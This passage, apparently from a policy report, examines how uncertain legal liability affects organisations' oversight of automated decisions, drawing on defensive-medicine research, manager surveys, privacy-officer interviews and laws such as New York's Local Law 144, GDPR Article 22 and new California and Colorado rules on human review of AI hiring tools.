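The formula may describe people's reactions badly even when the chances are known. It treats a 50% chance that a vague law applies as equivalent to a 50% chance that the authorities enforce a clear one. Feldman and Teichman (2009), in *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, gave several hundred students in Israel and the United States versions of a hypothetical scenario in which the expected penalty was the same but the source of the doubt differed. The students were less inclined to comply when the law was imprecise than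 when enforcement was imperfect, possibly because a vague law makes it easier for people to believe that what they want to do is legal.

Doubt about enforcement can have the opposite effect. *Ambiguity and legal compliance* reports a survey of 1,147 experienced drivers who watched videos of a speeding car. They generally chose to speed less when the chance of being caught was more ambiguous, especially when that chance was low. A deployer that knows its duties but cannot predict how active the regulator will be may therefore be more careful than one that is unsure what its duties are. However, both studies asked individuals about hypothetical choices, and a company with a legal department may weigh the risks more dispassionately.

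### How doctors respond to the threat of lawsuits

Medicine offers much better evidence of how people behave under uncertain liability. Malpractice law holds doctors to professional standards that leave much open to dispute, and hospital records show both what doctors did and what happened to the patient. Nearly a third of American doctors have faced a malpractice claim during their careers, although more than 70% of claims end without a payment.

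"Defensive medicine" means treatment decisions that doctors make mainly to reduce their legal risk. *Perceptions of Medical Malpractice Liability and Informed Consent Among Hospital Healthcare Workers* describes two forms. In "assurance", doctors order scans and consultations of little use, or write excessively detailed notes "for the file", which is a medical version of defensive documentation. In "avoidance", they turn away patients who seem likely to sue, or refuse to perform risky procedures. In the survey *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, fuller records and more scans and consultations were also among the most common defensive practices that emergency doctors in Türkiye reported.

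Such surveys cannot show what doctors would do if nobody could sue them. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, investigated this by studying the US Military Health System, where active-duty patients cannot sue the doctor or the government for negligent care at a military hospital. They can sue if a civilian hospital treats them under contract, and their dependants can sue in either place.

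Military and civilian hospitals differ in other ways, so the researchers measured how active-duty patients' treatment differed between the two, then compared this with the difference for patients who could sue in both. They also used the closure of several base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients to hospitals where they could sue.

The records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. When patients could not sue, hospital care cost about 5% less and doctors did 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no sign that these patients did worse on measures including deaths and readmissions. They call the evidence on spending "suggestive". The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) added in *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) that military doctors are more likely than other doctors to be on a salary, and that active-duty patients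 are unusually healthy. Doctors who earn more by ordering more tests might react differently to the threat of a lawsuit.

The study is good evidence that liability changes what professionals do, since two separate comparisons gave similar results. It is much weaker evidence that liability makes patients safer. The extra tests resemble option D, or something worse, because D at least prevented a little harm. However, deaths and readmissions are crude measures, and a scan that detects a disease earlier might help a patient without affecting either.

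Most other research compares American states before and after "tort reforms", which make lawsuits harder to win or less valuable. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* and concluded that caps on damages for pain and suffering generally reduce health care use and spending without harming patients. The results were mixed for diagnostic testing, which should have responded most. One study found that damage caps reduced X-ray orders, and another that they increased spending on imaging.

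*Defensive healthcare practice*, a systematic review of qualitative research, is more sceptical that lawsuits are the main cause of defensive practice. It cites an earlier review in which about half the studies found lower spending after tort reform and the rest found no significant effect. It argues that professional culture and regulation also encourage defensive habits, so changing the law on damages may achieve little by itself.

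If liability usually led to something like option C, quality should be higher where doctors face more of it. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that most showed no such association. An accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), objected that doctors understand the law poorly and barely respond to real differences in their legal exposure. A reform that no doctor notices cannot affect patients, so combining studies of such reforms with others could hide a real effect. This objection is reasonable, but it cannot explain everything, because damage caps reduced services and spending in many states, so some doctors or hospitals must have responded to them.

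Changes in the standard of care may matter more than changes in damages. American courts have traditionally judged doctors by the customs of their profession, so a doctor who does what other doctors do is fairly safe from liability. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, used hospital discharge records to study states that changed how they defined negligence. Treatment appeared to improve where the law began to expect higher clinical standards. They found no evidence that it got worse where the law began to accept lower standards, or where states capped damages.

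The finding fits the deterrence model, because a cap changes only how much a defendant pays, while a higher standard changes which conduct counts as negligent. It also bears on Edelman's account, because if courts judge AI oversight by what most employers do, a retailer that pays for a real review will gain no legal advantage from it.

Doctors may also be more sensitive to liability than companies. Malpractice insurance usually pays the damages, but Courtemanche and Garuccio point out that it does not protect doctors from the stress, lost time and harm to reputation of a lawsuit. A large retailer, by contrast, can leave a lawsuit to its lawyers. An injured patient is also usually more likely to discover that something went wrong than a job applicant whose CV nobody read.

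### What managers say they would do

Evidence about AI itself comes mainly from surveys. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, ran a randomised experiment on American managers. The working-paper version, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), gives the fullest account. The researchers surveyed managers online in August 2019 and kept the answers of 1,245 who worked in health care, retail or transport, at businesses with at least 50 employees.

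All the managers read a paragraph about companies benefiting from AI. The control group then read about the need to consider strategy, transparency, bias, safety and privacy, with no mention of law. Each of the other managers read one of four texts about regulation. All the managers then answered questions about their priorities, their hiring, how they would divide an AI budget, and how many business processes they would use AI for in the following year. The table shows the differences from the control group.

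| Text | What managers read | Issues they rated as more important | Share of AI budget for strategy | Planned use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI law | A proposed federal act would make firms disclose their AI systems and report on safety, bias and privacy | Safety | Up 3 percentage points | Down about 16% |
| Agency rules | The approach of the regulator for the manager's own industry | Safety, bias, transparency | Up 2.2 points | Small fall, not statistically significant |
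| Existing law | Negligence, employment and civil rights law already apply to AI | Safety, privacy | Up 2.7 points | Down slightly more than under the general law |
| Data privacy law | A new California law would require firms to disclose how they use personal data | Safety, privacy | No effect | Down, but significant only after adjusting for differences between managers and firms |

The text on existing law is the most relevant to uncertain liability, because it described no new duty. Managers read that a company might have to pay for harm from negligent use of AI and could face liability for hiring and dismissal decisions. These risks already existed, but reading about them reduced the managers' planned use of AI. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a reaction to uncertainty about how existing law applies. The managers may instead have forgotten about the law, in which case publicity about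 it could deter them as much as its vagueness.

The control group and the other managers planned AI budgets of roughly the same size, but those who read about the general law, agency rules or existing law gave more of the money to "developing AI strategy", mainly by spending less on training current employees and buying AI packages. Managers who read about existing law or data privacy also planned to hire more managers. Lee and colleagues conclude that regulation makes firms "think". These plans could be the start of real care, or they could mean paying more people to write policies. The survey's six budget headings did not include testing a tool or reviewing its decisions, so the answers cannot show whether managers were moving towards option B or option C. The cut in training is a bad sign for oversight, because a reviewer who does not understand a tool is unlikely to notice its mistakes.

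The researchers recommend rules tailored to particular industries, partly because the agency texts reduced planned use of AI less than the general law did. The comparison is a poor test of whether clear rules work better than vague ones, because the texts differed in much more than clarity. For example, the text for transport managers described a regulator that wanted to remove barriers to self-driving vehicles and preferred voluntary guidance. Managers may have found that reassuring because it meant less regulation.

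A second experiment gives a better idea of why fear of lawsuits might lead a company to give up a tool. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, asked American adults with management experience to decide whether companies should adopt AI for hiring and lending. Before their second case, some of the roughly 500 participants in one study read an article arguing that nobody can fully remove bias from AI. Others read one arguing that a biased algorithm may still be fairer than the people it replaces, and the rest read neither.

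Managers who read an article describing bias as inescapable expected more lawsuits (by about 0.2 standard deviations) and recommended AI less (by about 0.3), both modest effects. In the cases they considered, the algorithm produced smaller gaps between groups than the existing human process. Cowgill and colleagues point out that human decisions are harder to audit, so abandoning AI may protect a company from lawsuits without reducing discrimination. The article also changed what managers believed about bias, so the experiment cannot show how much of their reluctance came from fear of lawsuits.

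The participants' answers also partly supported the deterrence view. When Cowgill and colleagues asked them to imagine that engineers had spent six months correcting the algorithm's imbalances, the participants expected far fewer lawsuits and were more willing to recommend the algorithm. A company will invest in safety for legal reasons only if its managers believe that a safer tool lowers legal risk, as these managers apparently did.

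*How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, written for the Brookings Institution, acknowledges that the four-text experiment measured intent, not behaviour. Stated intentions cannot show whether any of the managers would have paid for the six months of work. Managers answering a survey can call safety very important without having to find the money or explain the delay, as they would at work. The regulatory texts may also have signalled which answers were respectable, and nobody followed the managers to see whether the effect lasted beyond the questionnaire.

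Research inside companies has produced little evidence that is stronger. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. They argue that the prospect of regulation can encourage companies to build staff and skills for responsible AI work. But 106 of the studies relied on interviews, and only two used controlled experiments. To learn whether liability leads deployers to option B or option C, researchers would need to compare companies' spending on review and their tools' errors before and after the companies' legal exposure changed.

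## The view that enforcement and expertise matter more than clarity

In the worked example, a vague law led the retail chain to pay for real testing once a court could see how its review worked in practice. A third group of scholars treats such scrutiny as the central issue. They argue that an open-ended duty can lead to real oversight if a capable regulator is likely to check and the organisation employs people who know what good oversight involves. Without these conditions, they expect organisations to treat even detailed rules as checklists.

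### Privacy officers in five countries

Much of the evidence comes from data protection law, which is similarly open-ended. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, professors at the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed the executives in charge of privacy at large companies in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. *Privacy in Europe* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2013) gave the first results from Germany, France and Spain. By the time they published a book on all five countries in 2015, they had done about 100 interviews, including some with regulators, outside lawyers and engineers. They chose companies that specialists regarded as leaders in the field, so their findings do not describe the average company.

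American privacy officers had little legal guidance, with no general privacy statute for businesses and no dedicated privacy agency. But in 1995 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, began to apply its broad power over "unfair and deceptive" practices to personal data. It held public workshops and later brought cases even against companies that had partly disclosed what they were doing. Forty-five states also passed laws requiring companies to tell people about data breaches.

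The officers said this uncertainty increased their influence, because senior managers could not look up the answer and had to rely on them. One recalled being told to create a "wonderful privacy program" and to work out what that meant. At one company, 20 people worked only on privacy and another 300 dealt with it inside the business units.

German officers had similar influence, although Mulligan and Bamberger stress in *Why Are German and U.S. Practices so Similar* that the two countries' regulation could hardly have differed more in substance. German law was comprehensive and required many companies to appoint an independent data protection officer. It therefore specified who was responsible, even where it left that person to judge what to do.

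Privacy officers had a different role in the other three countries. Bamberger and Mulligan told the legal scholar Daniel Solove in an interview that French regulators had traditionally decided what privacy meant, so company officers had little to interpret and ranked fairly low. Spanish officers concentrated on compliance and relations with government, and had limited contact with the teams that used the data. British officers also came from lower levels of management. According to the summary of their book, *Privacy on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan found the strongest privacy management in the countries with more ambiguous regulation, while more rule-bound countries tended towards compliance processes.

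Vague law cannot be the whole explanation, because it had earlier led companies to neglect privacy. A 1994 study by the management scholar H. Jeff Smith found that seven American companies had no privacy policy in several important areas and often ignored the policies they did have. Executives left the subject to middle managers, one of whom admitted that "we just try something". Smith blamed ambiguous American law and recommended clearer rules, overseen by a government board.

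Congress did not follow that advice, and the law was still a patchwork in 2012. But by then companies faced an active FTC, breach notices, a more interested press and a growing profession of privacy specialists. This is the best evidence in the research that enforcement and expertise matter more than clarity, because companies' behaviour changed while the law stayed ambiguous. The comparison is rough, though, because the two studies covered different companies, experts had recommended those in the later one, and the internet had made personal data much more important to business between the two studies.

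France allows a comparison within one country. Its regulator, the CNIL, used to require companies to notify it or ask permission before using personal data in many ordinary ways. One privacy officer described "paper mountains accumulating in their offices". The CNIL then replaced many of these filings with simplified rules, which freed staff for inspections. Inspections increased by half in 2012, and a 2011 law allowed the regulator to publicise them. Of the French companies in the study, 60% had been inspected in the previous few years.

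Some companies responded with more than paperwork. After the CNIL publicly reprimanded a tutoring company in 2010, an officer at another company warned its chief executive about the risk to the company's reputation. The chief executive agreed to pay for automatic audits and for pop-up messages in the fields where staff typed comments. Another company promoted its privacy specialist after an inspection. The rules had not become vaguer. One officer summarised the new approach by saying that companies had a rule to follow and "we will come and check".

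Bamberger and Mulligan conclude that a regulator is most likely to encourage serious work on privacy if it sets broad aims, consults openly and makes its enforcement public. Inside the company, the privacy officer needs access to the board, regular contact with outsiders, and trained colleagues in the teams that design products. For the retail chain, this would mean a senior person who could switch off the ranking tool over the recruitment director's objections, and recruiters who knew enough to report a problem to that person.

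### What the engineers saw

Ari Waldman objected that privacy officers describe their work more favourably than engineers experience it. An officer may sincerely believe that privacy is part of product design while the designers rarely think about it. Waldman's own interviews led him to see privacy compliance as largely symbolic.

Bamberger and Mulligan have a partial reply. They told Solove that they had interviewed engineers and others at the same companies as well as the officers, and their 2013 article adds that they reviewed organisation charts and process documents. But the article describes the engineers as responsible for carrying out the privacy policies, so they probably cared more about those policies than an ordinary product team did.

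The two sides may also have studied different parts of the industry. Bamberger and Mulligan looked for companies that others admired, so a poor record among less admired companies would not contradict their findings. They also did not set out to measure how well any company or country protected privacy. A company with 300 trained employees might still collect far more data than its customers would like. The interviews are therefore good evidence that enforcement and expertise change how companies organise themselves, but weak evidence that the people whose data those companies hold are better off.

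### Safety plans that companies write and the state checks

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) examines areas where regulators had more evidence about harm. It distinguishes three ways to regulate a company. The state can require a particular technology or method, such as a type of filter. It can set a result, such as a maximum level of emissions. Under the third approach, called management-based regulation, it can require the company to study its own risks and write a plan for controlling them.

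They recommend the last approach when companies differ too much for one method to suit them all and the state cannot easily measure the results. Otherwise, the state can usually set a method or a result directly. Oversight of hiring tools seems to meet both conditions. Retailers, hospitals and banks use very different systems, and no authority can easily count the good applicants a tool has wrongly rejected.

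The approach works only if companies have a reason to plan honestly and then do what they planned. Coglianese and Lazer model this as two decisions: whether to plan, and whether to carry out the plan. Let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the company's net gain from carrying out the plan, which is negative if the plan costs more than it saves. The company learns *M* only after planning. Let *P₁* be the expected penalty for not planning, and *P₂* the expected penalty for writing a plan and ignoring it. Both depend on the chance of being caught and the size of the fine.

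Once it has a plan, the company carries it out if *M* > −*P₂*, meaning that any loss is smaller than the expected penalty. Looking ahead, it therefore decides to plan if

E[max(*M*, −*P₂*)] − *C* > −*P₁*.

If a company gains from both planning and carrying out the plan, the state need not enforce either. If the company would gain from carrying out a plan but does not expect planning to be worthwhile, the state has to enforce only the planning. Coglianese and Lazer think that in most cases companies gain from neither step, so the state has to enforce both.

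In the model, a company may also prefer not to know about a problem that it would have to pay to fix. Suppose that planning has a 10% chance of revealing a change that would save the company $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so planning is worthwhile if it costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a hazard that the regulator will make the company spend $2 million to fix, the company loses $100,000 on average by planning, even before paying for the planning itself. It would then plan only if the expected penalty for not planning exceeded $100,000 plus the cost of planning. A retailer deciding whether to test its ranking tool for bias faces the same problem if the results could oblige it to replace the tool.

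Massachusetts law requires large users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but does not require them to follow their plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects in their plans. The state credited the law with part of a 41% fall in toxic chemical use between 1990 and 1999. However, toxic emissions also fell faster than the national average in many other New England states, which had no comparable law.

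American meat and poultry plants have to carry out their plans as well. Under rules issued in 1996, a plant must list what could contaminate the food at each stage, set limits at the points where it can control those hazards, monitor them, and state what it will do if it exceeds a limit. The Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01 and found significant violations at 44 of them, usually because the list of hazards was incomplete.

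The department had inspectors at every plant, but they were used to detecting bad meat by sight and smell. They could check whether workers followed a plan, but lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was any good. Its two largest inspection offices said they might need up to five more years to review all the plans. The regulator of fish processors, by contrast, visited each one only once a year. On about half of those visits, the production line it had chosen was not running, so inspectors could only read the paperwork.

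Food nevertheless seems to have become safer. Salmonella in meat and poultry fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product, and illnesses from the seven main bacteria that health authorities tracked fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these figures do not control for other causes. The department had also introduced numerical limits for salmonella alongside the planning rules, so some of the improvement may have come from a clear, measurable standard.

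Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that if a rule requires only "appropriate" procedures, inspectors cannot apply it consistently and companies can exploit its vagueness. But if the rule lists every step, companies lose the freedom to deal with their own risks. Some regulators combine a general binding rule with detailed guidance. Companies may depart from the guidance if they can justify the alternative, although in practice they may treat it as binding. Regulators can also let private auditors check compliance, but an auditor paid by the company has a reason to be lenient.

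### What helps and hinders people who work on AI

Deng and colleagues' review of 161 studies found that practitioners in the AI industry often cite legal risk when they ask managers for money or staff for this kind of work. The argument is most persuasive at companies that already have a strong compliance department. Some practitioners also appeal to the company's reputation. Others found that work on explaining a system's decisions gained support once customers asked for it, which suggests that deployers can influence developers by demanding evidence before they buy.

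Enforced law also seems to affect which problems practitioners notice. In European studies, practitioners often traced their awareness of responsible AI to data protection law. In four surveys that asked about concerns such as fairness, transparency and privacy, they consistently ranked privacy as the most important.

Obstacles are more common than successes. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave responsible AI work low priority, and more than 120 found that the people assigned to it often lacked the necessary training. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding them, then picked some to justify the system. In another, participants tried to remove sex bias by deleting the data on applicants' sex, but a system can still infer sex from other information.

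A few studies looked at finance, health care and human resources, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied. Companies there often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it. These studies support the claim about expertise fairly directly, because legal pressure was enough to create the requirement but the testing remained improvised.

The review gives less support to the idea that clarity hardly matters. More than 100 studies found that guidelines and tools were too abstract for practitioners to apply to the systems they were building. Deng and colleagues want rules that fit the decisions people make at each stage, but they warn that rigid templates encourage box-ticking. They suggest requiring organisations to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. Such a rule would specify the evidence an organisation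 must produce but let it choose the method.

Most of this research concerns people who build AI, who may have more technical help than an employer that buys a finished tool. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the United Kingdom, in jobs ranging from cybersecurity to customer support, whose employers used AI in their core business. Five were confused about how the EU's AI Act would affect them. Ten said they had to have blind faith in other companies' compliance, and two described financial pressure on auditors to approve it. Seven thought fines or orders to stop an activity helped at least somewhat to control companies, though five worried that fines were too low or ineffective. These interviews illustrate how a buyer without expertise may end up trusting a certificate that nobody has properly checked,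 but the participants were the researchers' own professional contacts, so the counts don't show how common these opinions are.

### How the predictions differ

All three views give enforcement some role. They differ more clearly over what a deployer will do if it fears the law but employs nobody who can test an AI system. If liability is enough, the deployer will hire someone who can, but if expertise is the main constraint, it may not know what to ask for and will probably buy a certificate instead. They also differ over what happens when a deployer has little to fear, as under New York City's hiring law, which state auditors found the city was enforcing poorly.

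Most of these scholars did not write about AI oversight, so the predictions below are inferences from their arguments.

| Question | If unclear law produces symbolic compliance | If uncertain liability produces care | If enforcement and expertise matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do deployers add a human to escape a law? | Yes. A nominal human becomes standard practice as organisations copy each other. | Sometimes, but many comply or give up the tool in case a court looks past the human. | Often where nobody checks, and rarely where a regulator examines how people make the decisions. |
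| Does that human catch errors, and does blame track error-catching? | The human catches few errors. Blame depends on whether a review took place, or falls on the reviewer. | The human catches more errors if careful review reduces the deployer's liability. | The human catches errors if trained, given time and authority, and tested. Blame alone changes little. |
| Do public buyers turn legal doubt into testing or paper? | Paper, such as questionnaires, vendor certificates and impact assessments. | Testing, if the buyer expects to pay for the harm. | Testing where the buyer has technical staff and an outside body checks its work, and paper elsewhere. |
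| Do contracts move risk to whoever can reduce it? | Rarely. They contain reassuring promises that nobody checks. | Usually, because both sides save money if the party that can prevent harm most cheaply bears the risk. | Only where the buyer knows enough to question the vendor and has the right to inspect the system. |

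## Whether organisations add a human to stay outside the law

Some laws on automated decisions apply only when a machine decides alone, or nearly alone. An employer that uses an AI tool to screen job applicants can obey such a law, or it can add a person to the process and argue that the law no longer applies. Applicants then lose the law's protections. They gain a human judgement, which may be what the lawmakers wanted, only if that person weighs each application properly instead of approving whatever the tool suggests.

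The employer may not have to add anybody. At the retail chain, a recruiter already looks at the ranked list, so whether the law applies can depend on how the chain describes what the recruiter does with it. Applicants and regulators rarely see enough of the process to dispute that description.

### New York City's hiring law

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the auditor's comparison of how the tool treats men, women and ethnic groups, and tell applicants about the tool. The law covers software whose score, classification or recommendation is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". On a natural reading, that includes almost any software whose rankings a recruiter takes seriously.

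The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then wrote a rule that limited this phrase to three situations. It applies when the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

Suppose the retail chain, hiring in New York, gives the score 40% of the weight, work experience 40% and the recruiter's impression 20%. The score does not count for more than experience, so the law does not apply unless the score overrules the rest. If the chain raised the score's weight to 41% and lowered experience to 39%, it would need an audit, even though the applicants and the software would be the same. A recruiter who has already seen the score may be unable to tell how much it affected their impression.

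The employer makes this judgement itself, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging it. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that two employers could use identical software but have different legal duties because they describe their internal processes differently. The law places no duties on vendors, most of which are based outside the city's jurisdiction. The city also keeps no central register of audits, so anyone looking for an audit has to search the employer's website.

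In a study by Wright and colleagues, 155 students acted as job-seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

The researchers refused to read these figures as evidence of mass evasion, because the silent employers could have had other reasons. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have used one without knowing about the law. Some may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law didn't cover their tool. Others may have been looking for an auditor, or may have paid for an audit and kept the result private because publishing it seemed risky. An employer could also have complied without the students seeing it, by emailing notices to applicants, or could have posted its documents where nobody would find them. The researchers use the term "null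 compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

The published audits are also hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported an impact ratio above 0.8. This ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often, so if a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Most hiring tools may pass this test, or employers with worse results may simply not have published their audits.

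Employers had a good reason not to publish a bad audit result. Local Law 144 does not forbid discriminatory tools, but a published audit can help someone sue under federal law, and no federal body has offered a safe harbour, a rule protecting employers that publish in good faith. According to *Null Compliance*, the city's fines could reach at most $547,500 a year, while a federal case could cost far more. An employer that classes its tool as outside the law does not have to find out what an audit would show, much like a company in Coglianese and Lazer's model that avoids learning about a hazard because it would then have to pay to fix it.

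Lara Groves and colleagues studied the law from the auditors' side in *Auditing Work* (2024), interviewing 16 people who worked with the new audit system. They concluded that the law's unclear definitions had left auditors, vendors and employers to settle among themselves what it meant in practice. They also blamed industry lobbying for narrowing the definition of a covered tool, and found that auditors struggled to obtain data and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Their findings closely match the process Edelman described, in which regulated organisations and their advisers define what the law requires. However, auditors mostly meet employers that have considered an audit, so their accounts provide little evidence about employers that never contacted an auditor.

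### Scope or enforcement

The city's weak enforcement could explain much of the silence, even if the definition played no part. The department acts on complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of none when they published. Applicants who don't know that a tool exists are unlikely to complain that its audit is missing.

In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025), the New York State Comptroller audited the department's work. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The auditors also called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and staff misdirected three-quarters of the calls. The department had received only two complaints in two years.

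Both sets of inspectors worked under the same statute and narrow rule, so the definition cannot explain why their counts differed so much. This is fairly strong evidence that poor enforcement missed problems a more careful inspector could have noticed. However, the 17 cases were only possible violations, and some of those companies may have had a good defence.

The definition still matters because it affects what an inspector has to prove. An inspector can easily see that a web page is missing, but showing that the page was required means learning how much weight the employer gave the score. Wright and colleagues note that the law gave the department no power to look for this evidence. A larger team of inspectors would therefore help less under the city's rule than under a rule that covered every tool that ranks applicants. Nobody has tested this by comparing the same inspectors under both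 definitions.

Neither the student survey nor the state audit found an employer adding a person to escape the law. Employers in New York would have had little reason to do so, because vendors did not seem to be selling tools that removed all human discretion, and most employers using such tools presumably already had a recruiter in the process. To stay outside the law, they needed a plausible claim that other criteria counted for at least as much as the score. The evidence fits the prediction that organisations use a way out of a law when nobody checks it, but it cannot show how many did so.

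### Token reviewers under European data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) looks even easier to avoid. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents or another law allows them, but generally have to let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result. Read literally, "solely" would let a company avoid the rule by having a clerk press a button to approve each decision.

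Europe's data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines adopted in 2018. The authorities require human oversight to be more than a token gesture, and expect the person overseeing a decision to have the authority and competence to change it. The guidelines do not bind courts, but judges have since reached similar conclusions in two important disputes.

In the first case, from Germany, a bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a score estimating how likely she was to repay. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it cited trade secrecy and gave her only general information. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision about her, because the bank had decided whether to lend. If that was right, and the bank's staff had played some part in the decision, neither company would have made a solely automated decision, and she would have had no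 rights under Article 22 against either.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The loan officer's presence therefore did not take the score outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The ruling leaves some doubt about how heavily a lender must rely on the score, since one that refuses nine in ten low-scoring applicants may argue that approving the tenth shows it decides independently. But it shifts the question from whether a person was present to what lenders usually do after receiving the score, which statistics can show.

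The second dispute involved drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal for suspected fraud. It said its software only flagged suspicious activity, which trained employees then investigated. A lower Dutch court accepted this account in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the result, finding that Uber had not shown that its employees' role was much more than symbolic. For example, Uber had not properly explained the employees' qualifications. In the Ola case, the court also treated automated fraud scores and deductions from drivers' earnings as automated decisions.

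The two Dutch courts illustrate the difference that Krieger and colleagues measured in American opinions. The lower court treated the existence of a review team as sufficient, while the appeal court asked what the team did. The appeal judges could do this because the company had to produce the evidence and the drivers, supported by a union and a data rights group, could bring a case themselves. New York's law lacks both features. The rulings show that a token reviewer can fail as a defence, but a few cases brought by well-supported claimants cannot show how many companies rely on one without being sued.

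The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 and has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but ministers can make regulations that specify which kinds of involvement count. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, has long advised that the involvement must be active, with a person reviewing the decision before it applies and having discretion to change it.

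The Act also means that British organisations gain less by adding a human reviewer to stay outside the law's scope, so they have less reason to pretend that a human takes a real part in the decision. They may now make most significant decisions entirely by machine, except where they use sensitive data such as health records, as long as they tell the person and let them object and obtain human intervention. A company that adds a reviewer at the start still avoids having to offer these safeguards, but it no longer needs the reviewer to make the decision lawful.

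### California's three-part test

From 1 January 2027, two American states will address the same problem with thresholds that Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls "vastly different" in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy association IAPP.

Rules from California's privacy regulator cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If a business meets all three requirements, the technology is outside the rules, and the business does not have to give people the notice, explanation and limited right to opt out that the rules otherwise require. An earlier draft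 also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, but the regulator dropped this after businesses objected.

This test requires much more than a signature. The retail chain's recruiter might meet it for the top twenty applicants by reading their CVs and being free to reject them. But for the applicant ranked 410th, nobody looked at anything except the ranking. To fall outside the rules entirely, the chain would need a competent person to examine the other 580 applications too. At three minutes each, that would take 29 hours for a single vacancy and remove much of the reason for buying the tool.

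An employer that adds a person to avoid California's rules could end up with real oversight if it does what the test requires. But the rules do not state how long an analysis should take, or presume that the machine made any decision that matches its output. An employer could write a policy that repeats the three parts of the test, train its recruiters for an hour and consider itself exempt. Whether that works will depend on how closely the regulator examines such policies.

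An exempt employer is also still subject to the state's discrimination law. Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have expressly covered automated systems that merely facilitate a human's employment decision. An employer whose careful recruiter uses a biased tool might therefore not have to give applicants a privacy notice, but could still have to answer a discrimination claim.

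### What counts as influence in Colorado

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced a broader 2024 AI law that had never taken effect, applies to technology used to "materially influence" important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and public benefits. The output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The definition does not depend on whether a person took part, which contrasts with California's approach, as the law-firm blog Byte Back (2026) observes.

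An employer could still try to rely on the Act's exclusions. The Act does not cover a tool used only to prepare material for a human reviewer, for example by summarising, organising or translating it, so a vendor might describe a ranked list as an organised one. That argument should fail for most ranking tools, because a companion exclusion for the same kind of activity is unavailable if the system produces a score, ranking or recommendation that materially influences the result. A vendor may have more success claiming the exclusion for software that writes a paragraph about each applicant, which can favour some people through what it mentions without ranking anyone.

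The legislature left the attorney general to clarify what material influence means. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards and asked the public to choose. Under Standard 1, an output falls outside the definition only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under Standard 2, it falls outside if it was not a substantial factor, which may be the case when other, independent factors played a significantly larger part.

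A score that accounts for a quarter of a hiring decision would be well above trivial and so within Standard 1, but an employer could plausibly argue that the other three-quarters put it outside Standard 2. Byte Back likewise concluded that Standard 2 would make it easier to claim that a technology falls outside the Act. Standard 2 also stretches the statute's words, since a factor can be well short of substantial without being trivial, and the Act's list of exceptions refers to "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses". New York's department had narrowed its law in a similar way by reading substantial help to mean the heaviest weight.

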